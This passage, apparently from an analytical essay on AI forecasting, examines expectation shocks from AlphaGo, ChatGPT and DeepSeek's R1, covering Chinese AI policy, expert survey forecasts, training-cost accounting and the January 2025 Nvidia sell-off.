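So very little of the jump remains when the programs run on similar, modest hardware. Hardware still may not explain the whole jump, because a better method can gain strength from extra hardware that wouldn't help an older one. Faster processors barely improved Go programs from about 2000 to 2006, according to computer-go.info. Brundage suggested running Crazy Stone or Zen on a comparable cluster to find out how much they would improve. Without that experiment, it is unclear how much of the jump on AlphaGo's full hardware came from the method.

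Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo's networks played at the level of the best existing programs without looking ahead at all. But others were using such networks too. Programmers had started trying them in late 2014, and a Facebook program, written by one or two people, had climbed two or three ranks in a few months to a solid 5 dan. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo, several of them experts in computer Go.

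AI Impacts, a research group that studies technological trends, has examined the same history but has not settled how to adjust for hardware. Its timeline, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), finds that programs took more than thirty years to go from human beginner to superhuman play, which it dates to 2017. The timeline does not correct for hardware. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* lists Go ratings adjusted for hardware as a "particularly important" case to check for the group's wider survey of technological jumps.

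Readers of DeepMind's January paper could have predicted the March result. Brundage extended the paper's curve relating hardware to playing strength from two seconds of thinking time per move to about five minutes, which gave AlphaGo roughly Lee Sedol's rating even without improvements to the program. He gave AlphaGo "a very good chance" of winning, while Lee expected to lose at most one game.

### A neglected problem and a large budget

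The old trend in Go reflected what a few programmers could do with ordinary machines. It was a poor guide to what a rich company would achieve with a serious effort, since none had yet made one. Champandard's experts had seen this possibility, but they couldn't know whether or when Google would pursue it.

A jump of this kind can happen on any measure that nobody with a large budget has worked on, so it is weak evidence that AI as a whole has sped up. It is also hard to repeat, because once the largest companies are spending heavily on a problem, nobody is left who can suddenly multiply the effort. To anticipate such jumps, forecasters should therefore consider how much more the richest interested organisation could spend, as well as how fast the scores have been rising.

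### Did AlphaGo change Chinese policy?

Kai-Fu Lee writes in *Excerpt*, from his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, that more than 280 million people in China watched AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol and that the country caught "artificial-intelligence fever" overnight. He also describes AlphaGo's 3–0 win in May 2017 over the Chinese champion Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. Less than two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national plan for AI. It set targets for China to match the most advanced countries in AI by 2020 and to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

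The phrase was already in use before the book came out. Axios' *Sunday's technology stories* (2017) credited it that July to *The New York Times*, whose reporter had spoken to two unnamed professors who advised the government on AI. Both said that the Go defeats had influenced the plan. Quartz, an article on the think tank CNAS's website (2017), and Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) all repeat the same two professors' account, so these reports amount to one piece of evidence. Though limited, it is good evidence because the professors had helped with the plan. In what it presents as a summary of Kai-Fu Lee's book, Harvard's Belfer Center attributes the targets to President Xi Jinping's personal reaction to the champion's defeat, but Lee's passage about the matches and the plan does not mention Xi.

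Ding also reports that searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, China's main search engine, had their biggest rise of 2016 right after AlphaGo's victory. At least part of the state was paying attention within weeks. Ding describes an April 2016 workshop where military thinkers, some from the Central Military Commission, discussed what the Lee match meant for command and decision-making.

People disagree about which AlphaGo match prompted China's AI plan. The South China Morning Post's *‘Made in China 2025’* puts the "Sputnik-like moment" at Ke Jie's defeat, but the dates make this very unlikely. The State Council's plan, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), is dated 8 July, only six weeks after Ke's last game. Chinese authorities had also blocked live coverage of that match, which fits poorly with the idea that it roused the nation. If AlphaGo influenced the plan, it must have done so mainly in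 2016.

Most of the other dates below come from Ding's report.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | "Made in China 2025" and "Internet Plus", industrial plans that include smart manufacturing and AI |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| April 2016 | Five-year plan for robotics |
| May 2016 | Three-year plan for "Internet Plus" and AI |
| July 2016 | The government names 15 scientific megaprojects, none of them for AI |
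| October 2016 | The White House issues the first of three reports on AI |
| February 2017 | "AI 2.0" becomes the sixteenth megaproject |
| March 2017 | The premier's annual work report mentions AI for the first time |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | National AI plan |

The plans of April and May 2016 came too soon after the Lee match to owe much to it. At the annual political meetings of March 2016, which had opened before the match, the heads of Baidu and the speech-recognition company iFlytek urged the government to make AI a national strategy. According to Ding, more Chinese AI companies appeared between 2014 and 2016 than in all earlier years combined.

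In July 2016, four months after the Lee match, the Chinese government chose its scientific priorities for the years to 2030 and left out AI, which weakens the Sputnik story. It added AI only after the Obama administration had published its reports on AI. Baidu searches for AI jumped again when the first report came out, and some analysts have noticed similarities between the reports and the Chinese plan. Ding thinks American policy may have served as a template, though he warns that foreigners tend to assume other governments react to events as their own would. His suggestion fits the State Council's stated reason, which was that the main developed countries were treating AI as a major strategy and rushing out plans of their own.

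Bureaucratic interests explain some of the rest. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) calls the document "a legacy of central planning" and describes the Ministry of Science and Technology, which had been losing influence, as the force behind it. The paper accounts for the plan without mentioning AlphaGo. The ministry then got the job of coordinating the work, which New America attributes to its role in earlier AI programmes. Pan Yunhe of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which had proposed "AI 2.0", became head of the plan's advisory committee, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

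China would probably have had a national AI plan by about 2018 even if DeepMind had never worked on Go. The Lee match may well have brought the plan forward or made its targets more ambitious, as the two professors believed. Sputnik had much the same effect on the National Defense Education Act, which also had backers before the shock.

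## ChatGPT, 2022: an existing capability reaches the public

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free web chatbot, on 30 November 2022. Unlike AlphaGo, which played better than any earlier Go program, ChatGPT added little to what OpenAI's paying customers could already do with its other models. Yet it probably caused the largest expectation shock in AI up to that time.

### What already existed

ChatGPT descends from GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which OpenAI described in May 2020. From June 2020, selected programmers could use it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. OpenAI dropped the waiting list for access in November 2021. Account holders could also use the model without writing code, by typing into a web page called the Playground.

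GPT-3 was awkward to use because OpenAI had trained it only to continue text. It might respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, since both occur in real documents. Users learned to phrase a request as the opening of a document that would contain the answer.

OpenAI fixed much of this by training InstructGPT, which became the API's default in January 2022, on human feedback. Contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. OpenAI used those rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to score answers. The difference between two answers' scores gives the chance that a person prefers one to the other. The formula is the one that the Epoch Capabilities Index applies to capability and difficulty, with a slope of 1. Finally, OpenAI adjusted the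 language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in March 2022 that people preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Tuning the full-sized model took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3 originally. GPT-3 already had most of the tuned model's abilities, but tuning made them much easier to use.

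OpenAI called its next models the GPT-3.5 series. It released text-davinci-002 through its API in March 2022 and text-davinci-003 on 28 November, two days before ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, ChatGPT came from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022. The company tuned it in much the same way as InstructGPT, but added conversations in which human trainers wrote both sides. ChatGPT's capabilities were roughly on trend.

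The chat format helped users because they could ask a follow-up question or complain about an answer without repeating everything. Programmers could already get this effect by resending the whole conversation with each request, but most people couldn't program. It also helped that ChatGPT was free and had no settings to learn, whereas text-davinci-003 cost two cents per thousand tokens (about 750 words) after a trial credit. The human feedback made offensive or useless answers rare enough for OpenAI to let in almost anyone.

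### What OpenAI expected

OpenAI called the launch a "research preview". Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2023 that employees had bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on 5 December 2022 that it had passed a million users, at least ten times the highest guess by people who had access to the model.

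Jan Leike, then one of OpenAI's research leaders, told *MIT Technology Review* in early 2023 that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than its predecessors and that the same basic models had been available through the API for almost a year. His colleague John Schulman said he had expected ChatGPT to gain a following but nothing like mainstream popularity. Both spoke after the launch, so the bets are better evidence of what staff expected. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and employees who had tried it may have found ChatGPT unimpressive by comparison.

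### How people reacted

Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, which became the best-known figure for its growth after Reuters reported it on 1 February. UBS relied on web-traffic data from Similarweb, which put ChatGPT's visitors at about 13 million a day. Such data extrapolate from a sample and can count one person with a phone and a laptop twice. OpenAI did not confirm the figure, and the 100 million users it announced in November 2023 were weekly, not monthly. Even if the true number was half the UBS estimate, ChatGPT had reached 50 million people in two months.

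*The New York Times* reported in December 2022 that Google's managers had declared a "code red" and reassigned several teams to AI products. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, later said that he had not issued a code red himself. Google learned from ChatGPT how many people wanted a chatbot, and that a competitor was willing to release one. Its researchers can't have learned much about the technology, because they had invented the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, in 2017, and Google had shown its own conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023. Two days later its parent company's shares fell by almost 8%, after reporters found a factual error in a Bard advertisement.

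Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI in January 2023, reportedly worth $10 billion, but newspapers had already written about the talks in October 2022. Investors more clearly changed their minds in May 2023, when Nvidia forecast quarterly revenue of $11 billion, about 50% more than analysts expected, and its shares rose 24% in a day.

Governments moved more slowly. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month in spring 2023, and China's rules for generative AI took effect that August. That autumn, President Biden signed an executive order on AI and Britain held an international summit on AI safety. But some important policies predated the launch. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China eight weeks before ChatGPT appeared.

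### What AI researchers thought before and after

AI Impacts, the research group that also studied progress in Go, surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023, so its results can show how researchers' opinions changed around the time of ChatGPT's launch. It published the first results in *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) on 3 August, almost four months before ChatGPT's release. The surveys asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also asked about "full automation of labor", which is defined in the same way but for every occupation instead of every task.

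| Survey | Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Year with a 50% chance of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| June to August 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The figures for the first three surveys come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. AI Impacts published the fourth survey only in September 2026, and its figures here come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report in Portfolio. That report gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 survey.

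None of these years is the typical respondent's own answer. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve, *F*, to each person's three points and averaged the curves of all *n* people:

$$\bar F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

The published date is the year *t* when this average reaches 50%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls, so a difference of a year or two means little.

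A thirteen-year shift is too large to explain this way. Grace and colleagues invited authors from six publication venues in 2023, up from two in the earlier survey, but found similar opinions in the new and old venues. The wording of the question mattered a great deal. Respondents asked to name a year for a given probability put even odds 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for a given year put them 34 years away. But even the longer estimate was shorter than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast, so researchers had changed their minds.

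It is much harder to say that ChatGPT changed them. In the fourteen months between the two surveys, OpenAI also released GPT-4, a real advance in capability; two widely signed letters warned about the dangers of AI; and governments began to discuss regulation. A survey in February 2023, after ChatGPT but before GPT-4, might have separated the effects of the two releases, but AI Impacts did not run one. AI researchers were also the people most likely to know about GPT-3 already.

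Researchers greatly revised their distant, general forecast but changed their expectations for particular tasks much less. Both surveys asked about the same 32 concrete tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good school essay. The expected dates moved earlier by only one year on average, and eleven of them moved later. The share of researchers who thought their own area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it rose only from 56% to 60%. Researchers may have come to believe that existing methods would go further than they had thought, or they may have absorbed the excitement around them, and the answers fit either explanation.

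Researchers' forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved by just one year between 2016 and 2022, even though GPT-3 came out in 2020. Either GPT-3 was roughly what they expected, or many of them had not realized what it could do. If the second is right, some of the 2023 revision was a late reaction to GPT-3.

Between October 2023 and December 2024, the forecast date moved another five years earlier, which suggests that researchers were responding to newer models as well. According to Portfolio, the median estimate of the chance that AI leads to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control was 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) reports that the median estimate for extremely bad outcomes was the same in 2023 as in 2016, so ChatGPT's first year seems to have made researchers expect powerful AI sooner without making them think it more dangerous.

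The 2024 figures call for more caution than the earlier ones. About 10% of those invited responded, compared with 15% in 2023, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts samples from. If company researchers expect powerful AI sooner than academics do, a sample that fully represented them would have given a date earlier than 2042.

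All of this is evidence of opinion, but only weak evidence of when such machines will arrive. In 2023, two questions that mean nearly the same thing got answers 69 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that experts have no track record in predicting general AI, so it is hard to know how far to trust them. AI Impacts itself recommends treating the dates as rough estimates.

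### Why the capability trend did not give the date

Grey and Segerie (2025) warn in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. The capability behind ChatGPT, by contrast, had existed for some time, and it surprised people because most had not seen it.

Most people base their view of a technology on the last time they tried it, and they have no reason to revise that view while the technology improves in laboratories and programmers' tools. Each improvement widens the gap between what the models can do and what the public believes they can do. An easy, free product then closes much of that gap within weeks. A capability trend helps to predict the size of the gap, but when it closes depends on when a company decides to open access. Forecasters in benchmark contests can therefore get every score right and still miss this kind of shock.

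The shock could easily have come at a different time. Anthropic had finished training the first version of its chatbot Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back, and Google had LaMDA. If either company had released its model to everyone that summer, the shock might have come months earlier, even though the trend in capability would have been the same.

If this explanation is right, we should find that earlier systems that drew little notice were either hard to access or not useful enough to the people who tried them.

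| System | First shown or released | Who could use it | Public reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meena (Google) | January 2020 | Google staff | Very little |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | June 2020 | Programmers, at first from a waiting list | Excitement, mostly among programmers |
| LaMDA (Google) | May 2021 | Google staff; a few outside testers from August 2022 | Headlines in June 2022, when an engineer claimed it was sentient |
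| BlenderBot 3 (Meta) | August 2022 | Anyone in the United States, free | Brief press interest in its rude answers |
| Character.AI | September 2022 | Anyone, free | A modest following at first |
| Galactica (Meta) | November 2022 | Anyone, free | Criticism for invented facts; Meta withdrew it after three days |

Meena and LaMDA fit the view that ChatGPT brought an existing capability to the public, because the public couldn't use them. BlenderBot 3 shows that free access and size were not enough. It had as many parameters as GPT-3, but its answers were often dull or wrong, so people had little reason to return. Galactica wrote fluent scientific text that readers could not trust, a serious fault in a tool for scientists. ChatGPT also invented facts, but people could use it for many things where this mattered less.

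Character.AI complicates the account of why ChatGPT caused a shock. Two of the engineers behind LaMDA founded the company, and its chatbot was free, conversational and fairly capable ten weeks before ChatGPT's release. It offered conversations with invented or famous characters, whereas ChatGPT would help with homework, letters and computer code, which probably explains much of the difference in public reaction. But that explanation is easier to give in hindsight, and even someone who fully understood in September 2022 how releasing an existing capability to the public could produce a shock might reasonably have expected it to come from Character.AI.

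## DeepSeek R1, 2025, and Kimi K3, 2026: low-cost models and the stock market

On 27 January 2025, a week after the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released its model R1, Nvidia lost about $593 billion of its market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day on Wall Street. A month earlier, DeepSeek had reported training R1's base model for less than $6 million, but many investors had only just heard the figure. Eighteen months later another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which was not especially cheap, and share prices fell again.

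### From the technical report to the sell-off

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | DeepSeek releases its model V3 and a report that gives the training cost |
| 10 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases a free phone app that runs V3 |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1, built on V3, for anyone to download |
| 22 January | AI shares rally after President Trump announces Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres |
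| 24 January | The app has more than a million downloads |
| 26 January | Marc Andreessen calls R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" |
| 27 January | The app tops Apple's US chart of free apps, and Nvidia closes down 17% |

The app's release date and chart position come from Dawn's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025), and the download count is an estimate from Appfigures' *DeepSeek Crossed a Million Downloads and is About to Challenge ChatGPT* (2025).

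Share prices are supposed to reflect public information almost at once, so a month's delay needs explaining. Nvidia's shares were about as high on 24 January as at Christmas. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from the days after the sell-off, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of DeepSeek's American competitor Anthropic, argues that people reacted to the wrong model. He calls V3 the real innovation and says his company noticed it at the time. But V3 appeared in Christmas week, and the cost figure was in a long engineering paper.

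R1 was easier to understand. DeepSeek claimed that R1 matched o1, OpenAI's best reasoning model, and charged a small fraction of o1's price. R1 also showed users its reasoning, while o1 showed only the answer. Amodei suspects that showing the reasoning was one of the main reasons R1 got so much attention, although it was only an interface choice.

Even so, investors took another week to react. US exchanges were closed for a holiday on the day of the release, and four ordinary trading days followed. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), by a Bank of Italy economist, places the main price movement between 24 and 27 January, after the first adoption figures and outside analyses had circulated. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) found that weekly posts on the social network mentioning DeepSeek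 peaked around R1's launch and then fell to a low level. Weekly counts are too coarse to show whether online discussion moved the market or the reverse, but the million downloads came before the market reacted.

An investor who already knew about V3 could still have learned two things that week, though neither concerned how much computation a good model needs. The app's popularity showed that ordinary customers would use a cheap Chinese model, and the spreading alarm suggested that other investors might sell.

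### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek worked out its training cost by multiplying the hours its chips had run by an assumed rent. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the main stage of training used 2.664 million chip hours. Teaching V3 to handle longer documents took another 119,000, and the final tuning took 5,000. At $2 an hour:

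$$2{,}788{,}000 \text{ hours} \times \$2 = \$5.576 \text{ million}$$

The number of hours is believable. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter in use per token, which gives

$$6 \times (37\times10^{9}) \times (14.8\times10^{12}) \approx 3.3\times10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

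This comes to about 340 trillion operations a second for each chip over the 2.664 million hours, roughly a third of the H800's rated speed with 16-bit numbers, which a competent team can achieve. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general scaling formulas to reach a similar figure of about 2.5 million hours, and concludes that V3 is consistent with known scaling laws. Both calculations rely on DeepSeek's own count of its training tokens. Amodei points out that outsiders can verify the size of a published model but not how much data it was trained on.

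The $5.576 million is the rent for one successful training run. DeepSeek's report states that the figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments on methods and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips. V3 learned some of its reasoning from the outputs of an R1-series model, and the 5,000 hours of tuning seem too few to include that model's training.

The omitted expenses were probably far larger than the cost of the run itself. Amodei cites reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion. At that price, $20,000 a chip, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would have cost about $41 million to buy. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* mentions outside estimates for the V3 project ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

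The figure is still useful when compared with figures that count the same things. Taboga quotes estimates from Stanford's AI Index of $79 million for training GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which are 14 to 34 times V3's cost. But Meta reported using 30.84 million hours on H100 chips to train Llama. At DeepSeek's rate of $2 an hour, that comes to about $62 million, or 11 times V3's cost instead of 30. The saving is still impressive, though Llama was unusually expensive for its level of performance because it used all 405 billion of its parameters for every token.

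DeepSeek revealed the cost of turning V3 into R1 only in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on the model. The updated *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the details:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example answers | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

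Some coverage presented the total as the cost of the whole model. The subtitle of Elizabeth Gibney's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, in Scientific American, gives the cost as $300,000, although Gibney explains in the article that this comes on top of about $6 million for V3. Before rounding, the two costs add up to about $5.9 million. The $300,000 figure also excludes preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with different chips.

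### How DeepSeek saved computation

Three methods account for much of V3's efficiency. One is the mixture of experts, in which the developer divides large parts of the network into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, about one in eighteen, for each token, so it can store a great deal of knowledge while needing only the computation of a much smaller model. But the router tends to send every token to the same few experts, and the others learn little. To counter this, DeepSeek added an adjustable bonus to each expert's score in the router. The training program lowered the bonus when an expert received too many tokens and raised it when the expert received too few.

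The second method, multi-head latent attention, saves memory when the model is running. A language model writing a reply stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them at each step. In a long conversation, they fill much of a chip's memory, which limits how many users the chip can serve at once. DeepSeek's method compresses each token's keys and values into one shorter list and stores that instead. This mostly makes the model cheaper to use, which matters a great deal for a model like R1 that may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers.

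DeepSeek also did most of the heavy arithmetic in training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The 8-bit numbers take up half the space, and the chip can process them about twice as fast. Rounding errors are a danger in a run this long, so DeepSeek kept higher precision for the sensitive steps. DeepSeek says it was the first to show that 8-bit training works for an extremely large model.

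Anyone following DeepSeek closely had expected part of this. The company had already used its mixture-of-experts design and compressed memory in V2, released in May 2024, and Google researchers had built very large mixture-of-experts models years earlier.

### Was the cost on trend?

Amodei's essay contains the best-known argument that V3 should not have surprised anyone. He guesses that better methods and hardware cut the cost of a given level of performance about fourfold a year. He compares V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he says cost "a few $10M's" to train and was 7 to 10 months older. Since he thinks V3 was also the weaker model, he adds a factor of about two for quality. The expected saving is then

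$$\text{expected cost ratio} = 4^{t} \times q$$

where *t* is the gap between the two models in years and *q* is the allowance for lower quality. A full year and an allowance of two give 4 × 2 = 8, which is Amodei's figure. It would be "totally normal", he writes, for V3 to cost about eight times less than American models developed a year earlier. He concludes that DeepSeek was on trend at best, and probably not even that.

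He has rounded in his own favour, though. The 7 to 10 months he gives for the gap imply a ratio between 4.5 and 6.3, not 8. Sonnet's cost is also uncertain, because he declines to state it exactly. For several combinations of gap and Sonnet cost, the table shows how many months DeepSeek's $5.576 million is ahead of or behind his trend of fourfold a year.

| Assumed cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12-month gap, twofold quality allowance | 7-month gap, twofold quality allowance | 7-month gap, no quality allowance |
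|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 7 months behind | 2 months behind | 4 months ahead |
| $30 million | 3 months behind | 2 months ahead | 8 months ahead |
| $40 million | 1 month behind | 4 months ahead | 10 months ahead |

So "on trend" fairly describes the middle of the range, but V3 could have been well ahead of the trend if it was as good as Sonnet. The fourfold yearly gain is also a guess. Other estimates differ a good deal, and a slower rate would make V3 look further ahead. The calculation does rule out the claim that reached most of the public, that V3 had cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) repeated that claim. On Amodei's trend, a fiftyfold saving takes almost three years.

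Amodei had two reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement. His company sells competing models, and he wanted the United States to tighten its controls on chip sales to China, which is the essay's stated purpose. If DeepSeek had shown that good models need few chips, the controls would look pointless. He argues that every developer will spend what it saves on training still better models, so the number of chips will matter as much as before. He is open about these interests and praises DeepSeek's engineers warmly. Still, the reader has to take his word for what Sonnet cost and for his view that it remained well ahead of V3 in Anthropic's private tests.

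Some other evidence supports him on capability. R1 was about two months behind the later trend line on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In DeepSeek's own comparison, R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while o1 scored 75.7%. R1 scored higher than o1 on a set of programming problems, 65.9% to 63.4%, but much lower on short factual questions, 30.1% to 47.0%.

R1's price fits Amodei's argument less well. R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI had charged $60 for o1-preview, the first version of o1, since September 2024. That is a 27-fold difference within about four months. Amodei's example of a normal price decline is a tenfold drop in the 15 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and at that rate a 27-fold drop takes nearly two years. For buyers of reasoning models, R1 was a cost shock, roughly a year and a half ahead of trend.

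But OpenAI had been almost the only seller of such models, and its price had to cover more than the electricity and the chips. On 31 January, eleven days after R1, OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, at $4.40 per million output tokens. OpenAI can't have designed and trained o3-mini in eleven days, so at least two companies already had the technology for much cheaper reasoning. R1 probably made it harder for OpenAI to keep its prices high, which benefited customers, but a lower margin for one seller is no reason to expect weaker demand for chips.

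### The case that R1 mattered more

Dario Amodei found R1 much less interesting than V3 because he thought R1 essentially repeated what OpenAI had done with o1. A reader of *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a copy of his essay posted on the forum LessWrong, objected that he had left out R1-Zero. The reader quoted ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, which considered R1-Zero "significantly more important" than R1.

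DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, directly to V3's base model. Developers had usually begun by showing a model many worked solutions written or checked by people. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), published in *Nature*, describes how DeepSeek skipped that step. DeepSeek gave the model problems with known answers, and a simple program rewarded it for correct answers and for using the required format. The program did not reward any particular way of reasoning.

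The model tries each problem several times, and the training compares the attempts with one another. If attempt *i* earns the reward *rᵢ*, its score is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely. Earlier methods usually trained a second large network to judge how well an attempt was going. Comparing attempts within a group makes that network unnecessary, which saves a lot of computation.

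During this training, R1-Zero's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without being shown how. It was unpleasant to use, because it mixed English with Chinese and followed precise instructions only 46.6% of the time on one test, compared with 83.3% for the finished R1. But R1 scored only slightly higher on the AIME, at 79.8%, and did worse on the science questions. The human examples and later tuning had made the model easier to use, but the reasoning ability was mostly there without them.

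Worked solutions by skilled people are slow and expensive to collect, but mathematics and programming have plenty of problems with checkable answers. The method was also public, and Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Gibney that almost all work on reinforcement learning in language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way.

Outsiders can't tell whether R1-Zero advanced the frontier, because OpenAI has not published how it trained o1. If OpenAI's researchers already knew that pure reinforcement learning worked, DeepSeek's contribution was to make that knowledge public. I think this largely reconciles the two sides.

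Amodei was discussing cost and ARC Prize was discussing method, so V3 could be on the expected cost curve while most researchers still learned something new from R1-Zero's method.

Media reports in January said that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. If it had, OpenAI would have paid part of R1's true cost. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though V3's training data came from the web and must have included some AI-written text. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure that R1 hadn't been trained on OpenAI's outputs, but other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work suggested to him that DeepSeek's method was good enough without them.

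*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes much further than ARC Prize and treats R1 as a sudden break in the evolution of AI. Its evidence includes the fall in Nvidia's shares and a drop in the cost of a training run from over $100 million to a few million. The fall in Nvidia's shares is evidence of a shock to expectations, which nobody disputes. The cost comparison has the accounting problems described above.

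Chinese state media accept that R1 was a milestone but object to comparing it with Sputnik. People's Daily Online argues that each side in the Cold War kept its best technology to itself, while DeepSeek gave its model away, and that China sees technology as a public good. The difference in openness is real, since the Soviet Union did not publish the plans of its R-7 rocket and anyone can download R1. People's Daily Online also complains about "arbitrary chip restrictions", so it, like Amodei, uses DeepSeek to support a position on export controls, though the two want opposite policies.

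### Why chipmakers fell and their customers mostly did not

The losses on 27 January show fairly clearly that investors were worried about companies that supply data centres. *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, a Reuters report from that day by Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, lists falls of 17.4% for the chipmaker Broadcom, 19.1% for Marvell and 29.9% for Vertiv, which supplies data-centre equipment. Power companies that had risen on hopes of selling electricity to data centres also fell, Vistra by 28.3% and Constellation by 20.8%. The largest chip buyers did much better. Microsoft lost 2.1%, while Amazon and Meta rose slightly.

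One would expect these losses if investors thought AI would need less computation. It is hard to think of other news that would hurt an electricity company in Texas and help Meta on the same morning. So DeepSeek very probably caused most of the fall, even though the facts about V3 were a month old.

The dollar loss was a record partly because Nvidia was so large, worth about $3.5 trillion before the fall. Nvidia also held the previous record, a loss less than half as large in September 2024. In percentage terms, it was Nvidia's worst day since March 2020. The shares recovered some of the loss the next day. Gulf Today's *DeepSeek's AI model jolts global tech firms* (2025) reports that they were up nearly 6% in Frankfurt, and they closed about 9% higher in New York.

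Amodei called the fall "baffling". Sellers reasoned that if a model needs a tenth of the computation, developers will buy a tenth of the chips, which is true only if people use the same amount of AI as before. If usage grows more than tenfold because AI is cheaper, total demand for chips rises, which economists call the Jevons paradox. Taboga's figures fit this effect. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, weekly usage grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026.

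The growth shows that the sellers' prediction was wrong, at least over eighteen months. Cheap models may not have caused the growth, since demand might have risen anyway as models improved. OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch models, and the share of its traffic going to the four largest American laboratories' closed models fell from 64% to 23%, even as those models' volume grew almost fortyfold. The threat to those laboratories' market share may have been more serious than the threat to Nvidia.

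### Two releases in 2026

DeepSeek released a new flagship model, V4-Pro, in April 2026. The release did no visible damage to Nvidia, which closed that day with a market value above $5 trillion, up from about $2.9 trillion after the record loss that DeepSeek caused in January 2025.

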